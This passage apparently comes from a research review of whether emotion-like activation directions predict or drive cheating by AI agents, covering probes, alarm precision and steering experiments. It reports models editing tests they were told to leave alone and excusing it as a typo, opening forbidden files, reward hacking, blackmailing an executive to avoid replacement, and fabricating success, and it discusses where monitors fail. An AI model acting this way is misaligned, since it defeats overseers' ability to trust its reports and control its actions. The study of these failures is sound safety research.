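*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) cautions that in such tasks, an agent that sees an obvious contradiction may conclude that the assignment is broken and repair the test openly, which is hardly cheating. Qwen's behaviour partly supports this, because it justified its edits by saying that the test contained a typo. But it had been instructed not to modify the tests, so the edits broke a rule whatever the motive.

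The second setting avoids this problem because its tasks have honest solutions. The model gets competitive programming problems and a function called zzz that returns the answer, but is told to solve the problems itself. Gemma never used zzz and solved all 38 of the hardest problems it was given, so the researchers tested it on part of CheatBench instead. In that part, the agent prepares a document for a client, and a reviewer rejects every version but reveals where a competitor's finished document is stored. Opening and copying that document counts as cheating.

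Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues aligned the cheating runs at the first forbidden act. Runs without a cheat have no such act, so on ImpossibleBench the researchers aligned them at the turn when the cheating runs typically cheated. This compares the two groups at a similar point in the work, which matters because task badness rises as failures accumulate.

### The rise before a cheat

The researchers expressed each reading as a percentage of the overall size of the activations. In the 48 Qwen runs that cheated on ImpossibleBench, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first test edit. In the 48 runs that did not cheat, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The readings of the two groups diverged about five turns before the edit. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher in the last three turns before the edit than it had been ten to twenty turns before it.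 The AUROC of 0.77 is based on the size of this rise.

Five turns is short notice in a long run, since Qwen typically made its first edit around turn 45 on the task where it cheated most. By turn 40 it may already have been considering the edit, and the reading would then reflect a plan being formed rather than pressure that leads to one. The timing of the peak fits this explanation. The reading was highest in the turn after the first edit, while the model was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone. A monitor could use a sign of either one, but only a sign of pressure that came before the plan would support the claim that pressure drove the model to cheat.

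After the model cheated, the reading fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% over the last three turns of the run, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In runs where the model kept failing honestly, the reading was still 5.6% at the final submission. A reading taken only at the end would therefore have made the cheating runs look like successes and raised concern about the honest failures instead.

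The pattern was less clear elsewhere:

| Model | Opportunity to cheat | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Task badness before the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Contradictory tests | 48 | 48 | Rose over ten turns |
| Qwen3.6-27B | The zzz function | 5 | 19 | Rose, but in very few runs |
| Gemma-4-31B | Contradictory tests | 46 | 49 | Rose, with a smaller gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | Competitor's document | 43 | 72 | Higher only at the cheat itself |
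| GPT-OSS-20B | Contradictory tests | 15 | 15 | Did not separate the groups |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The zzz function | 14 | 40 | High throughout in both groups |

On the contradictory tests, Gemma's readings at the point of cheating averaged 0.67 standard deviations higher in runs where it cheated than in the others. If the readings follow bell curves, a random cheating run would have a higher reading than a random non-cheating run about 68% of the time.

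In the CheatBench runs, the signal had little chance to build over repeated failures, because most of the Gemma runs that cheated opened the competitor's document after at most one rejection. The rejection notice also contained the document's location, so the jump in the signal when the model cheated may be a response to the rejection. The instructions never explicitly prohibited using the document. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suspect that task badness rises only when a model knows it is breaking a rule, but one setting isn't enough to establish that.

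After 23 failures on one problem, GPT-OSS reasoned that it was required to produce a solution, that it couldn't, and that it might cheat by calling zzz. Many people would call that desperation. But task-badness readings were just as high in the GPT-OSS runs that failed without cheating, so an alarm based on them would not have separated those runs from the ones that cheated. The researchers suggest that the models may differ because Qwen reasons at length between actions, while GPT-OSS issues one command after another with little reasoning, but they did not test this. A developer who wanted to use the signal in a fourth model would have to validate it from scratch.

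### Why a fixed alarm level fails

The simplest alarm would go off whenever task badness reached a set level. This works badly in Qwen because runs start from different baselines. If one run stays at 6% throughout and never cheats, and another climbs from 3% to 5.5% and then cheats, an alarm set at 5.5% goes off in both, and it goes off earlier in the run that never cheats. Comparing each run with its own past avoids this problem. By the time it cheated, the typical cheating run had a higher reading than in 95% of its earlier turns.

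To see what a fixed level costs, imagine 1,000 runs of which 50 involve cheating. The 5% rate is an assumption, chosen to represent a model that cheats only occasionally. At best, the alarm catches all 50. It also goes off in about 694 of the other 950, because 73% of Qwen's non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated. The share of alarms that are right is then at most

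$$\frac{50}{50 + 694} \approx 6.7\%$$

Someone who picked runs at random would be right 5% of the time. The alarm would flag 744 out of 1,000 runs, and reviewers would learn almost nothing from a flag.

An alarm based on the rise should do better. With the same error rates as the imaginary alarm described earlier (70% of cheating runs caught, 30% of the others flagged), it would catch 35 cheats and raise 285 false alarms, so about 11% of its alarms would be correct. That figure is twice the base rate, but it is probably too optimistic, because a live monitor would have to check every turn, and a temporary rise at any of many points in an honest 45-turn run could trigger a false alarm. Measuring the rise also requires readings from at least ten turns earlier, so the alarm can't warn of an agent that cheats almost immediately, as Gemma did with the competitor's document.

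The assumed 5% could be far off for a given model. Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents in situations designed to elicit cheating, and average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Rates in ordinary use may be much lower. The wording of the instructions can also change the rate greatly. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any flawed tests. If the 73% figure held for GPT-5, the fixed-level alarm would be correct up to 94% of the time under the looser instructions and about 1.4% of the time under the stricter ones.

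### The emotional part and the task part

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into an emotional part and a task part, then compared how well each warned of cheating. The rise in the emotional part separated cheating from non-cheating Qwen runs with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the task part and 0.77 for task badness as a whole. These were the best three of the 62 directions they compared.

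Both the emotional part and the task part give some warning of misbehaviour, but neither is clearly the better predictor. The emotional part scored higher, but with 48 runs in each group, each figure could be off by around 0.09 in either direction, so the order might well change in a new sample. The task part is also whatever remained after the researchers removed the emotional part, and some of it may have nothing to do with the task.

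Among single emotions, "remorseful", "guilty" and "ashamed" rose before the cheat, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74, while "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" fell. People usually feel remorse after doing wrong, so its rise beforehand is another hint that the model was already considering the edit.

The fall in calm contrasts with Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which found that pleasant emotions were stronger just before the model took destructive actions. A monitor for distress might therefore flag a model that is about to tamper with a test but miss one that is about to wipe a database.

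The results from Gemma 3 27B suggest a similar limit. Jhaveri and colleagues found that frustration and desperation readings slightly improved predictions of the model's next step. The probes were built from separate stories about setbacks that contained no misbehaviour, which makes the result more impressive. But almost all of the extra misbehaviour after repeated rejection consisted of opening a forbidden answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. When the researchers gave the rejected model arithmetic with mistakes to correct, it did no worse than usual. Frustration may therefore help predict how a model responds to particular temptations but be of little use for predicting its conduct in general.

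### Forecasting from what a model has learned

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, forecast cheating during training without using any emotional vocabulary. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, worked on programming problems and was scored by a flawed set of tests. It could pass these tests with any of three known tricks, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed which solutions worked.

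At intervals, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. They showed every checkpoint the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of these solutions for which the checkpoint earned at least 4 on all three questions.

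The three abilities appeared in order. The model could judge correctness by about step 27 of training, predict what the tests would accept by step 47 and explain how to exploit them by step 103. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating on at least a quarter of attempts in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. Beigi and colleagues call 0.35 a descriptive threshold, so a developer who had to pick one in advance might get a shorter or longer warning. The researchers found the same order with nearby values.

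The better evidence comes from comparing checkpoints that were cheating equally often at the time. Among checkpoints that cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts, those with low PRIME scores still cheated in about 5% twenty training steps later, while those with high scores had reached 37%. The score therefore improves on predictions made from the current cheating rate alone.

A model can keep a high PRIME score while rarely cheating. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating fell from 40% to 3% of attempts, but its score stayed at about 0.73. When they switched back to the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score measures an ability the model has learned, so a forecaster also has to know whether using it will be rewarded.

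PRIME also can't predict which run will go wrong, which is what someone watching an agent at turn 40 needs to know. It describes a version of the model, as the keepers' labels described a particular chimpanzee's temper, and would help a developer decide whether to continue training. We don't know how well PRIME works outside programming, or with tricks the researchers haven't already catalogued.

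### Forecasting the next step from context

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) introduced a monitor for single answers, trained to recognise the activations of models that had been trained to cheat. It could often detect cheating while the text still looked harmless. Unlike task badness, it measures signs of the misbehaviour itself. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) builds on this monitor to try to predict an agent's next action.

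The agents played a text game about household tasks. The researchers had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. The agents ran on versions of the same models, trained on different mixtures of honest and cheating examples. At each step, the researchers recorded the monitor's reading, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and facts such as the step number and the previous action. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the next action and tested it on games they had not used to fit it.

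In Qwen, the monitor's reading alone was barely better than guessing at predicting undesirable actions in general, which included invalid moves and moves that undid progress (AUROC 0.57). Adding uncertainty and context raised the AUROC to 0.67. For outright cheating, the AUROC was 0.77 with the reading alone and 0.76 with everything else added. So context helped to predict undesirable actions in general, but there is little evidence that it helps to predict cheating. Uncertainty did slightly increase the share of cheating alarms that were correct.

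Of the 7,322 steps, 184 (2.5%) led to a cheating action. If an operator flagged the 20% of steps with the highest readings, about 1,460, the flags would catch 68% of the cheating actions, or about 125. Roughly one flag in twelve would be right, which is more than three times better than chance, but the operator would still waste a lot of attention on false alarms. The versions of Qwen also cheated at very different rates, so the readings may predict cheating partly because they reflect which version was playing.

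As with task badness, the version with the highest average reading did not cheat the most. The Qwen version trained only on cheating examples had an average reading of 0.97 and cheated in about 2% of its actions, while a version trained on an even mixture averaged 0.89 and cheated in 45%. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the reading reflects a tendency that leads to cheating only when the situation offers a way to act on it. They also found no consistent rise in the reading before risky actions across versions. The gradual build-up in Qwen3.6-27B may therefore be specific to task badness, or to long programming tasks on which an agent repeatedly fails.

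### Can an outside reader do as well?

Reading a model's activations is useful only if they reveal more than the visible record does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) measures how well monitors can predict misconduct from early steps that each look innocent. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes its criteria, adjusts the weights and discusses which applicants suit which staff, all in preparation for favouring certain candidates. Monitors see only the steps before the first openly unethical one. Their scores combine the share of unethical cases they catch with the share of their accusations that are right, and a monitor that called every case unethical would score 0.667.

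Human readers scored 0.907, and Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 when asked for its judgement. A probe on the activations of the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators who did very badly. GPT-5-mini also wrote the sequences around a hidden aim, so the early steps may contain more clues than a real agent would leave. The probe measured a model that was reading about someone else's conduct, so the result is not evidence against probing an agent that is about to act.

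But the task badness results still need a comparison with an ordinary reader. Researchers could cut off the Qwen transcripts five turns before the cheat, and the other runs at the matching point, then ask a capable model which agents will go on to edit the tests. If the model reached an AUROC of 0.77, operators could do without the probe.

The reader would have to watch what the agent does as well as what it writes. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. After seven failed checks, it searched the computer for a colleague's designs. It then reasoned that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file with its next command. The search was a reason to expect dishonest work, even though the stated intention suggested honest work.

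## Is it the emotion or the failing task that changes behaviour?

Task badness tends to rise before Qwen cheats, but the rise may not cause the cheating. As an agent keeps failing, it runs out of options, its distress readings rise and it gets closer to cheating. Watching more runs won't show whether the distress or the lack of options leads to the cheating, because the two occur together.

Steering can separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the failing task, because researchers can change one direction in the model's activations while keeping the task and instructions the same. They can also compare runs steered with an emotion direction to runs steered with a direction for the state of the task.

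### Predicting and controlling are different

The direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a model's activations can contain readable information that has no effect on its output.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model's activations separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Adding the direction for "this is invented" made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, though one might expect it to make the model admit that it doesn't know.

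In the same model, one direction could be used both to predict and to prevent another behaviour, wrapping output in unwanted formatting marks. Adding the direction stopped the behaviour every time, and none of 100 random directions had that effect.

A probe that predicts perfectly can still be a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe perfectly distinguished coding from reasoning in Llama 3.1 70B. Steering with the probe's direction left the model's average tool use on maths problems at 1.24, while steering with a direction of the same length found by subtraction reduced it to 0.24.

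A signal that predicts cheating can serve as an alarm even if it is only a by-product of the real cause. Preventing cheating by changing the model's internal state requires a direction in that state that controls whether the model cheats.

### What a fair steering test needs

A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, and this alone can prevent blackmail if the model can no longer write a coherent email. Researchers therefore compare a push in the direction they are studying with pushes of the same size in random directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a push in a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one.

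One random direction is rarely enough as a control, as the GPT-OSS-20B experiment in *Breaking Bad* shows. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction while the model worked on a programming problem with the forbidden zzz function available, and cheating fell from 18.7% to 4.0%. They also tried two random directions. The first left cheating at 18.7%, so if it had been the only control, the effect would have looked specific to task badness. The second cut cheating to 0.7%, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer, and the model then solved the problem honestly in 60% of runs. The reduction from task badness was therefore not specific to that direction by the rule the researchers had set in advance.

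If a direction affects behaviour more than many random directions do, the model is responding to something about that direction, but not necessarily to the concept it is named after. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one being tested. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) confirmed this limitation in Qwen3-14B. Comparison with directions that have related meanings is a harder test.

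Researchers also have to check that the steered model still works. Standard benchmarks help, but they can miss damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings that lowered four models' scores on three common benchmarks by at most a few percentage points. Raj found that some of these settings still damaged abilities the benchmarks didn't cover.

### Steering Qwen away from cheating

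Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did their main steering experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, using programming tasks with contradictory tests. They measured each dose as a fraction of the overall size of the activations, so a dose of −0.25 means subtracting a direction scaled to a quarter of that size. On the task where unsteered Qwen cheated most, they subtracted several directions at this same dose:

| Direction subtracted | Runs that cheated |
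|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task badness, task part only | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |

The "hard but progressing" direction comes from stories about difficult work that is slowly moving forward, so it tests whether difficulty alone matters. Nostalgia has no obvious connection with programming, yet subtracting it reduced cheating by 14 percentage points, so it is a more demanding comparison than the random direction. Measured against nostalgia, subtracting the impossibility direction barely reduced cheating, subtracting desperation reduced it moderately, and subtracting task badness reduced it a great deal.

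The Qwen comparison used only one random direction, which offers little reassurance after the GPT-OSS result. The four comparison directions that had meanings of their own partly make up for this, since none of them came close to task badness.

The effect also grew with the dose. Subtracting half as much task badness left cheating at 83%, while a dose of −0.375 reduced it to 10%. On a second task, where unsteered Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. Adding desperation at +0.25 raised it to 83%, so task badness had a clearly larger effect than desperation only when the researchers subtracted them.

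At moderate doses, steering changed how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes. When steering reduced task badness, Qwen still recognised that no honest solution could pass, but runs that didn't cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. Runs that did cheat typically made their first forbidden edit at turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. When steering increased task badness, Qwen noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. In both cases, its excuse for editing the test was that the test contained a typo.

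Qwen's language became more resigned as task badness increased. In one run, it wrote that it had been "going in circles" and that there was no other way to make the test pass. Its tone and behaviour changed together, unlike in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where stronger desperation produced more cheating but the prose stayed composed. A reader of the steered Qwen transcripts would have had some reason to call the model desperate or demoralised.

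### Splitting task badness in two

To find out which part of task badness was responsible, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered with its emotional part and its task part separately.

The emotional part most resembles "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and points away from "content", "calm" and "peaceful". The task part has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with a direction for impossible tasks, which was built from separate stories with the emotional content removed. At least some of the task part therefore concerns the work itself.

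The researchers rescaled both parts to the same length and subtracted each at −0.25. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the task part reduced it to 70%. The two parts had been about equally good at warning of cheating, so an engineer would have had little reason to choose between them from the warnings alone.

Equal doses show how strongly each part acts for its size, not how much each contributes to the 39% that the whole direction achieved. Since the emotional part makes up only 34% of the squared length of task badness, subtracting the whole direction at 0.25 subtracts these amounts of the emotional part and the task part:

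$$0.25 \times \sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.15 \qquad 0.25 \times \sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.20$$

The model gets a smaller dose of the emotional part than it did when that part was tested alone. Steering with each part separately at these smaller doses would show how much of the effect comes from each.

The test may also underestimate the effect of the task part. If half of that part's squared length were unrelated to the task, a dose of 0.25 would include a task-related component of only about 0.18. This dilution could explain some of the gap between 33% and 70%.

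### What the split does to the two views

The result mostly favours the emotional view. When the researchers subtracted the emotional part, Qwen cheated much less, even though it faced the same contradictory tests and still identified them as contradictory. Identifying the contradiction was therefore not enough to produce the usual rate of cheating. Subtracting the emotional part also worked at least as well as subtracting task badness as a whole, so leaving out the task content did not weaken the effect.

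But the result doesn't support "desperate" as the best word. Subtracting desperation alone left cheating at 64%, almost twice the rate after subtracting the emotional part, which is a broad mixture of unpleasant emotions and a lack of calm. In this setting, "the model was in a bad way" would describe the cause better than "the model was desperate". The specific emotion did matter in the blackmail results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where strengthening "sad" reduced misbehaviour. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues prefer not to call task badness an emotion, and describe it as the model's general interpretation of how its work is going.

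The experiment is evidence against a simple version of the situational view, in which the model cheats because it represents the task as impossible. If that were right, subtracting the impossibility direction should have reduced cheating by much more than subtracting the nostalgia direction, but the difference was three percentage points. However, Peiris means a wider range of circumstances than impossibility, and the experiment had no directions for the others.

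She could also object to how the researchers made the split. If emotion directions partly capture circumstances, as she argues, then removing the emotional part first attributes all the overlap between emotion and circumstances to emotion.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in two dimensions the emotion direction is (1, 0), a direction for having few options left is (0.8, 0.6), and task badness is (0.96, 0.28). The emotion direction accounts for 0.96² ≈ 92% of task badness. But the few-options direction accounts for

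$$(0.96 \times 0.8 + 0.28 \times 0.6)^2 \approx 88\%$$

Researchers could call task badness almost entirely emotional or almost entirely situational, depending on which directions they remove first. A useful next experiment would reverse the order. Researchers would build several dozen directions for circumstances, remove those from task badness first, and steer with what remains. If the remainder still sharply reduced cheating, Peiris's objection would be much weaker.

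There is some evidence that a direction that represents progress can change behaviour without being obviously emotional. Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along their value axis, which represents being on the right track. Steering towards high value made the model stick with its approach to maths problems and predict more often that its answer would be correct, while steering towards low value made it backtrack. They didn't give the model opportunities to cheat, so we can't compare this effect with the one from task badness.

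### Doses larger than anything natural

A steering dose of 0.25 is about ten times the natural rise in task badness before a typical Qwen cheat. If the effect were proportional to the dose, the results at 0.125 suggest that a change the size of the natural rise would alter the cheating rate by about three percentage points on the first task and six on the second. This rough estimate could be too low, because the researchers steered at only one layer, while a natural state may involve many. But it suggests that ordinary changes in task badness explain only part of ordinary cheating, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also conclude.

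The effect of steering may not even be proportional to its strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering on simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. In two models, the directions that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change in the activations. Scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. So a direction that changes behaviour at high strength may not recreate a state the model enters on its own.

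In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a direction from sentences about painful situations and added it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The model had to choose between two buttons, one that permanently deleted the user's poems and photos of their children and one that did nothing. Without steering, the model never chose deletion. With the pain direction, it chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 59% for sadness, 13% for random directions and 3% for fear.

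The difference between emotions became clearer when the harmless button turned on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photos 83% of the time under pain but only 10% under sadness. Of 100 more random directions tested on four such choices, at most five matched pain's effect on any one choice. The model also answered factual questions as accurately as before, so general confusion doesn't explain the result.

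But the same model behaved quite differently without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues tested it on 140 conversations in which a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed it. Such conversations activate the pain direction naturally, yet the model never pressed the deletion button in 560 choices. Anyone who had used the steering experiment to predict those choices would have been wrong every time, though deleting family photos is an extreme act and the model might have chosen differently if the act were milder.

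Even the steered choices are hard to interpret as the behaviour of someone in pain. The steered model was asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, and on 52% of prompts it named the harmful button both times. Steering seems to have pushed the model towards that button whatever the question, so the choices can't show that it wanted to do harm.

Jhaveri and colleagues applied small doses of desperation steering to Gemma 3 27B, where the desperation probe had slightly improved predictions of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour fell by 4.0 percentage points, but steering with a random direction of the same size lowered it by 4.2. They consider this weak evidence against a causal role because the doses were small. Still, desperation may help to predict rule-breaking in this model without contributing to it.

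### Gemma cheats less on one task but not on another

In Gemma-4-31B, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a weaker version of the Qwen result. On contradictory tests, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 42% to 31% at a dose of −0.06 and to 20% at −0.12. Adding it at +0.06 raised cheating to 56%. Random directions made no significant difference. Subtracting desperation at −0.12 reduced cheating to 28%, so in this model it worked nearly as well as subtracting task badness.

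On CheatBench, which tempted the model with a competitor's finished document, steering had no clear effect. Gemma cheated in 35 of 100 runs without steering, 32 with task badness subtracted, 43 with it added and 37 with desperation subtracted. This fits the researchers' suspicion that task badness matters only when the model knows it is breaking a rule. If so, a forecaster needs to know how the model interprets the rules as well as how badly the task is going.

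However, the CheatBench experiment used task-badness steering only at a strength of 0.06, whereas the clear reduction on the contradictory tests came at twice that strength. With 100 runs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It shows that the Qwen result doesn't carry over automatically, but it only weakly supports that suspicion.

### Less cheating because the model no longer notices failure

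At a dose of −0.5, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. In one reply, it took the letter F, which marked the failure, as confirmation of a pass.

The problem began at lower doses. In runs where the model didn't cheat, 99% of its replies after a rejection mentioned the contradictory tests at −0.25, but only 54% did at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. The 10% cheating rate at −0.375 therefore comes partly from a model that had begun to lose track of its failures. The 39% cheating rate at −0.25 is more trustworthy, because the model still described the problem with the tests correctly and its benchmark scores stayed within two points of normal.

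Ordinary tests could easily have missed this fault. At −0.5, Qwen lost 5.8 points on a set of maths word problems and 3.7 on a general knowledge test, which a developer might accept in exchange for no cheating. It also solved the solvable version of the programming task in all 20 runs. That check couldn't reveal the fault, because a model that believes the test has passed is usually right when it can solve the task.

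Jhaveri and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma 3 27B to respond less emotionally to rejection, then gave each one the same conversation histories. All of them had lower frustration and desperation readings than the original model and misbehaved less. But for most versions, the improvement was about as large after neutral conversations as after ones with rejection, so it had little to do with how they handled rejection.

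Only two methods reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused. One trained the model to have a joyful character, and the other used documents that presented failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. Both made the model worse at repairing mistakes. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original model.

The methods tried so far do not seem to separate distress from the recognition of failure in these models. Suppressing the distress might produce an agent that cheats less but confidently hands over broken work. The agent could also become more dangerous in other ways, since strengthening calm emotions made Claude Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions.

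### A small study of blackmail in Gemma 3 12B

In a follow-up to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, one researcher tested how emotion steering affects blackmail in Gemma 3 12B. The model plays an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time, it blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. The same model did so in only 28% of baseline runs in the earlier study, so the higher rate may not be typical.

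The researcher compared activations from runs that ended in blackmail with activations from runs that didn't, and couldn't reliably tell them apart at the point where the model first noticed that it had leverage. A probe could distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.74 by the end of the model's reasoning, just before it acted. A monitor might use such a late warning to stop an email before it goes out.

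The direction behind that warning was almost useless for controlling the model's behaviour. Subtracting it at three layers left blackmail between 53% and 60%, which is within chance variation of 67% in such a small study. Removing it completely from every layer reduced blackmail to zero, but only because all fifteen runs turned into gibberish.

A direction running from calm to desperate worked much better. The researcher built it from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation and differed only in the emotion, so it should capture less of the circumstances than a direction built from stories would. Steering towards calm reduced blackmail to 13%, and every output was still coherent. Steering towards desperation raised it to 80%, although a fifth of those outputs were incoherent.

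Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. With 15 runs, the rates would mean 10 blackmailing runs at baseline, 2 under calm steering and 12 under desperation steering. Chance would rarely produce the drop from 10 to 2, but could easily produce the rise from 10 to 12. The evidence that calm steering reduces blackmail is therefore much stronger than the evidence that desperation steering increases it.

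Even the calm result lacks the right comparison, because the researcher didn't test random directions at that dose. At double the dose, calm steering eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent, while four random directions made every output incoherent. This suggests that the model responds differently to the calm direction than to random ones. The researcher estimates about an 80% chance that the steering effect is real, but only about a 50% chance that emotion is what matters.

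One reason for the doubt is that the emotion direction and the decision direction largely overlap, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The emotion direction may work because of the part that differs, or because the researcher applied it at a different layer and on a different scale. Steering with both directions at the same layer and dose would help show which explanation is right.

The study also didn't include a steering direction for the model's circumstances, so we don't know whether one would have worked as well. Circumstances made a large difference in the earlier study. When the prompt contained both the threat of replacement and a conflict between the assistant's goal and the company's, the model blackmailed in 28% of runs. With only the threat it did so in 1%, and with only the conflict it never did. Both views can account for this, because a less desperate situation should also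 produce less desperation. To test between them, someone could remove the goal conflict from the prompt and add desperation by steering. If blackmail returned, it would mean that the emotion direction can replace part of the situation. If it didn't, the contents of the prompt would be more useful to a forecaster than the model's level of desperation.

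## Does emotional language in a transcript predict later actions?

Distressed language in a transcript predicts more distressed language in the same conversation, but the evidence that it predicts cheating, deleted files or other misbehaviour is much weaker. This matters because most people who read about an AI incident can't see the model's activations. They must judge from a transcript, or a few screenshots of one, whether an agent that berates itself is more likely to misbehave than one that stays businesslike.

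### Distress under repeated rejection

Soligo and colleagues gave tasks to nine models from seven families and rejected every answer, right or wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests or simple questions, such as the capital of France. In the longest version, after the model attempted an impossible puzzle, they told it seven times that its answer was wrong. A judge model rated frustration from 0 to 10, and scores of 5 or more counted as highly negative.

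The judge found highly negative emotion in over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's eight-turn runs, but in less than 1% of runs by each model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its responses near the top of the scale broke down into capital letters, sad faces and pleas to stop. The choice of model is therefore the first thing to consider when forecasting the tone of a long, frustrating session.

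The same word can also mean different things in different models. Soligo and colleagues compared each model's most and least frustrated responses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "ugh" and "argh" distinguished the most frustrated responses, which were otherwise calm analysis with the odd capitalised word. Gemma's distinctive words included "struggling", "myself" and "breath". An "ugh" is therefore close to the most distress Claude showed in these tests but would hardly stand out in Gemma.

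Gemma received another rejection on every turn, so the rising scores alone can't show that earlier distress leads to more distress. A separate test suggests that it does. Soligo and colleagues took responses that scored 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, reworded the rest and had several models continue from there. A version of Gemma that they had trained to stay calm scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations, though it otherwise almost never did. None of the models consistently recovered.

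### What distressed models did next

Soligo and colleagues mostly recorded self-criticism. The clearest change in conduct came after repeated rejections, when Gemini Flash wrote that it would stop trying and would not respond to messages containing only "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Refusing does change what the model does for the user, but a calm assistant might also stop if it kept getting such unhelpful feedback.

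According to press reports, Gemini deleted a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Such reports can't support a forecast unless someone also counts the times Gemini had a similar outburst and deleted nothing.

Ren, Li and colleagues found in *AI Wellbeing* (2026) that models also try to end bad experiences when they get the chance. This goes further than refusing a task, but it doesn't show that distressed wording predicts when a model will try to leave.

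Jhaveri and colleagues tested the link between tone and misbehaviour more directly. Gemma 3 27B could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false claim or quit. Its frustrated tone did not reliably improve predictions of what it would do over those based on the number of rejections.

The content of a transcript may be more useful than its tone for predicting later actions. In one run, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now use the file-reading tool to open the answer key. It didn't sound distressed, but a reader could have predicted its next action from the plan it described.

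The state of the task can also be a warning sign, even without emotional language. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, reports that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at the point where the run could no longer succeed. If an agent can no longer finish its task, a reader has good reason to check any claim that it did, whether the agent sounds desperate or cheerful. However, someone watching a live run has to guess whether it has reached that point, though researchers can identify it afterwards.

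### Training the distress away

Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring Gemma. They told it that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win. This lowered its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its responses still scored 5 or more. Training it to imitate calm responses also failed. One version slightly increased the distress, perhaps because it made Gemma's answers much longer.

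Direct preference optimisation worked. It trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making one response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of puzzle responses, one calm and one frustrated. The share of highly negative responses across all their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on the maths and reasoning benchmarks they checked. However, the judge sometimes counted emotional responses as calm. One response in the calm set scored 0 even though Gemma wrote that it felt terrible for leading the user on "a wild goose chase".

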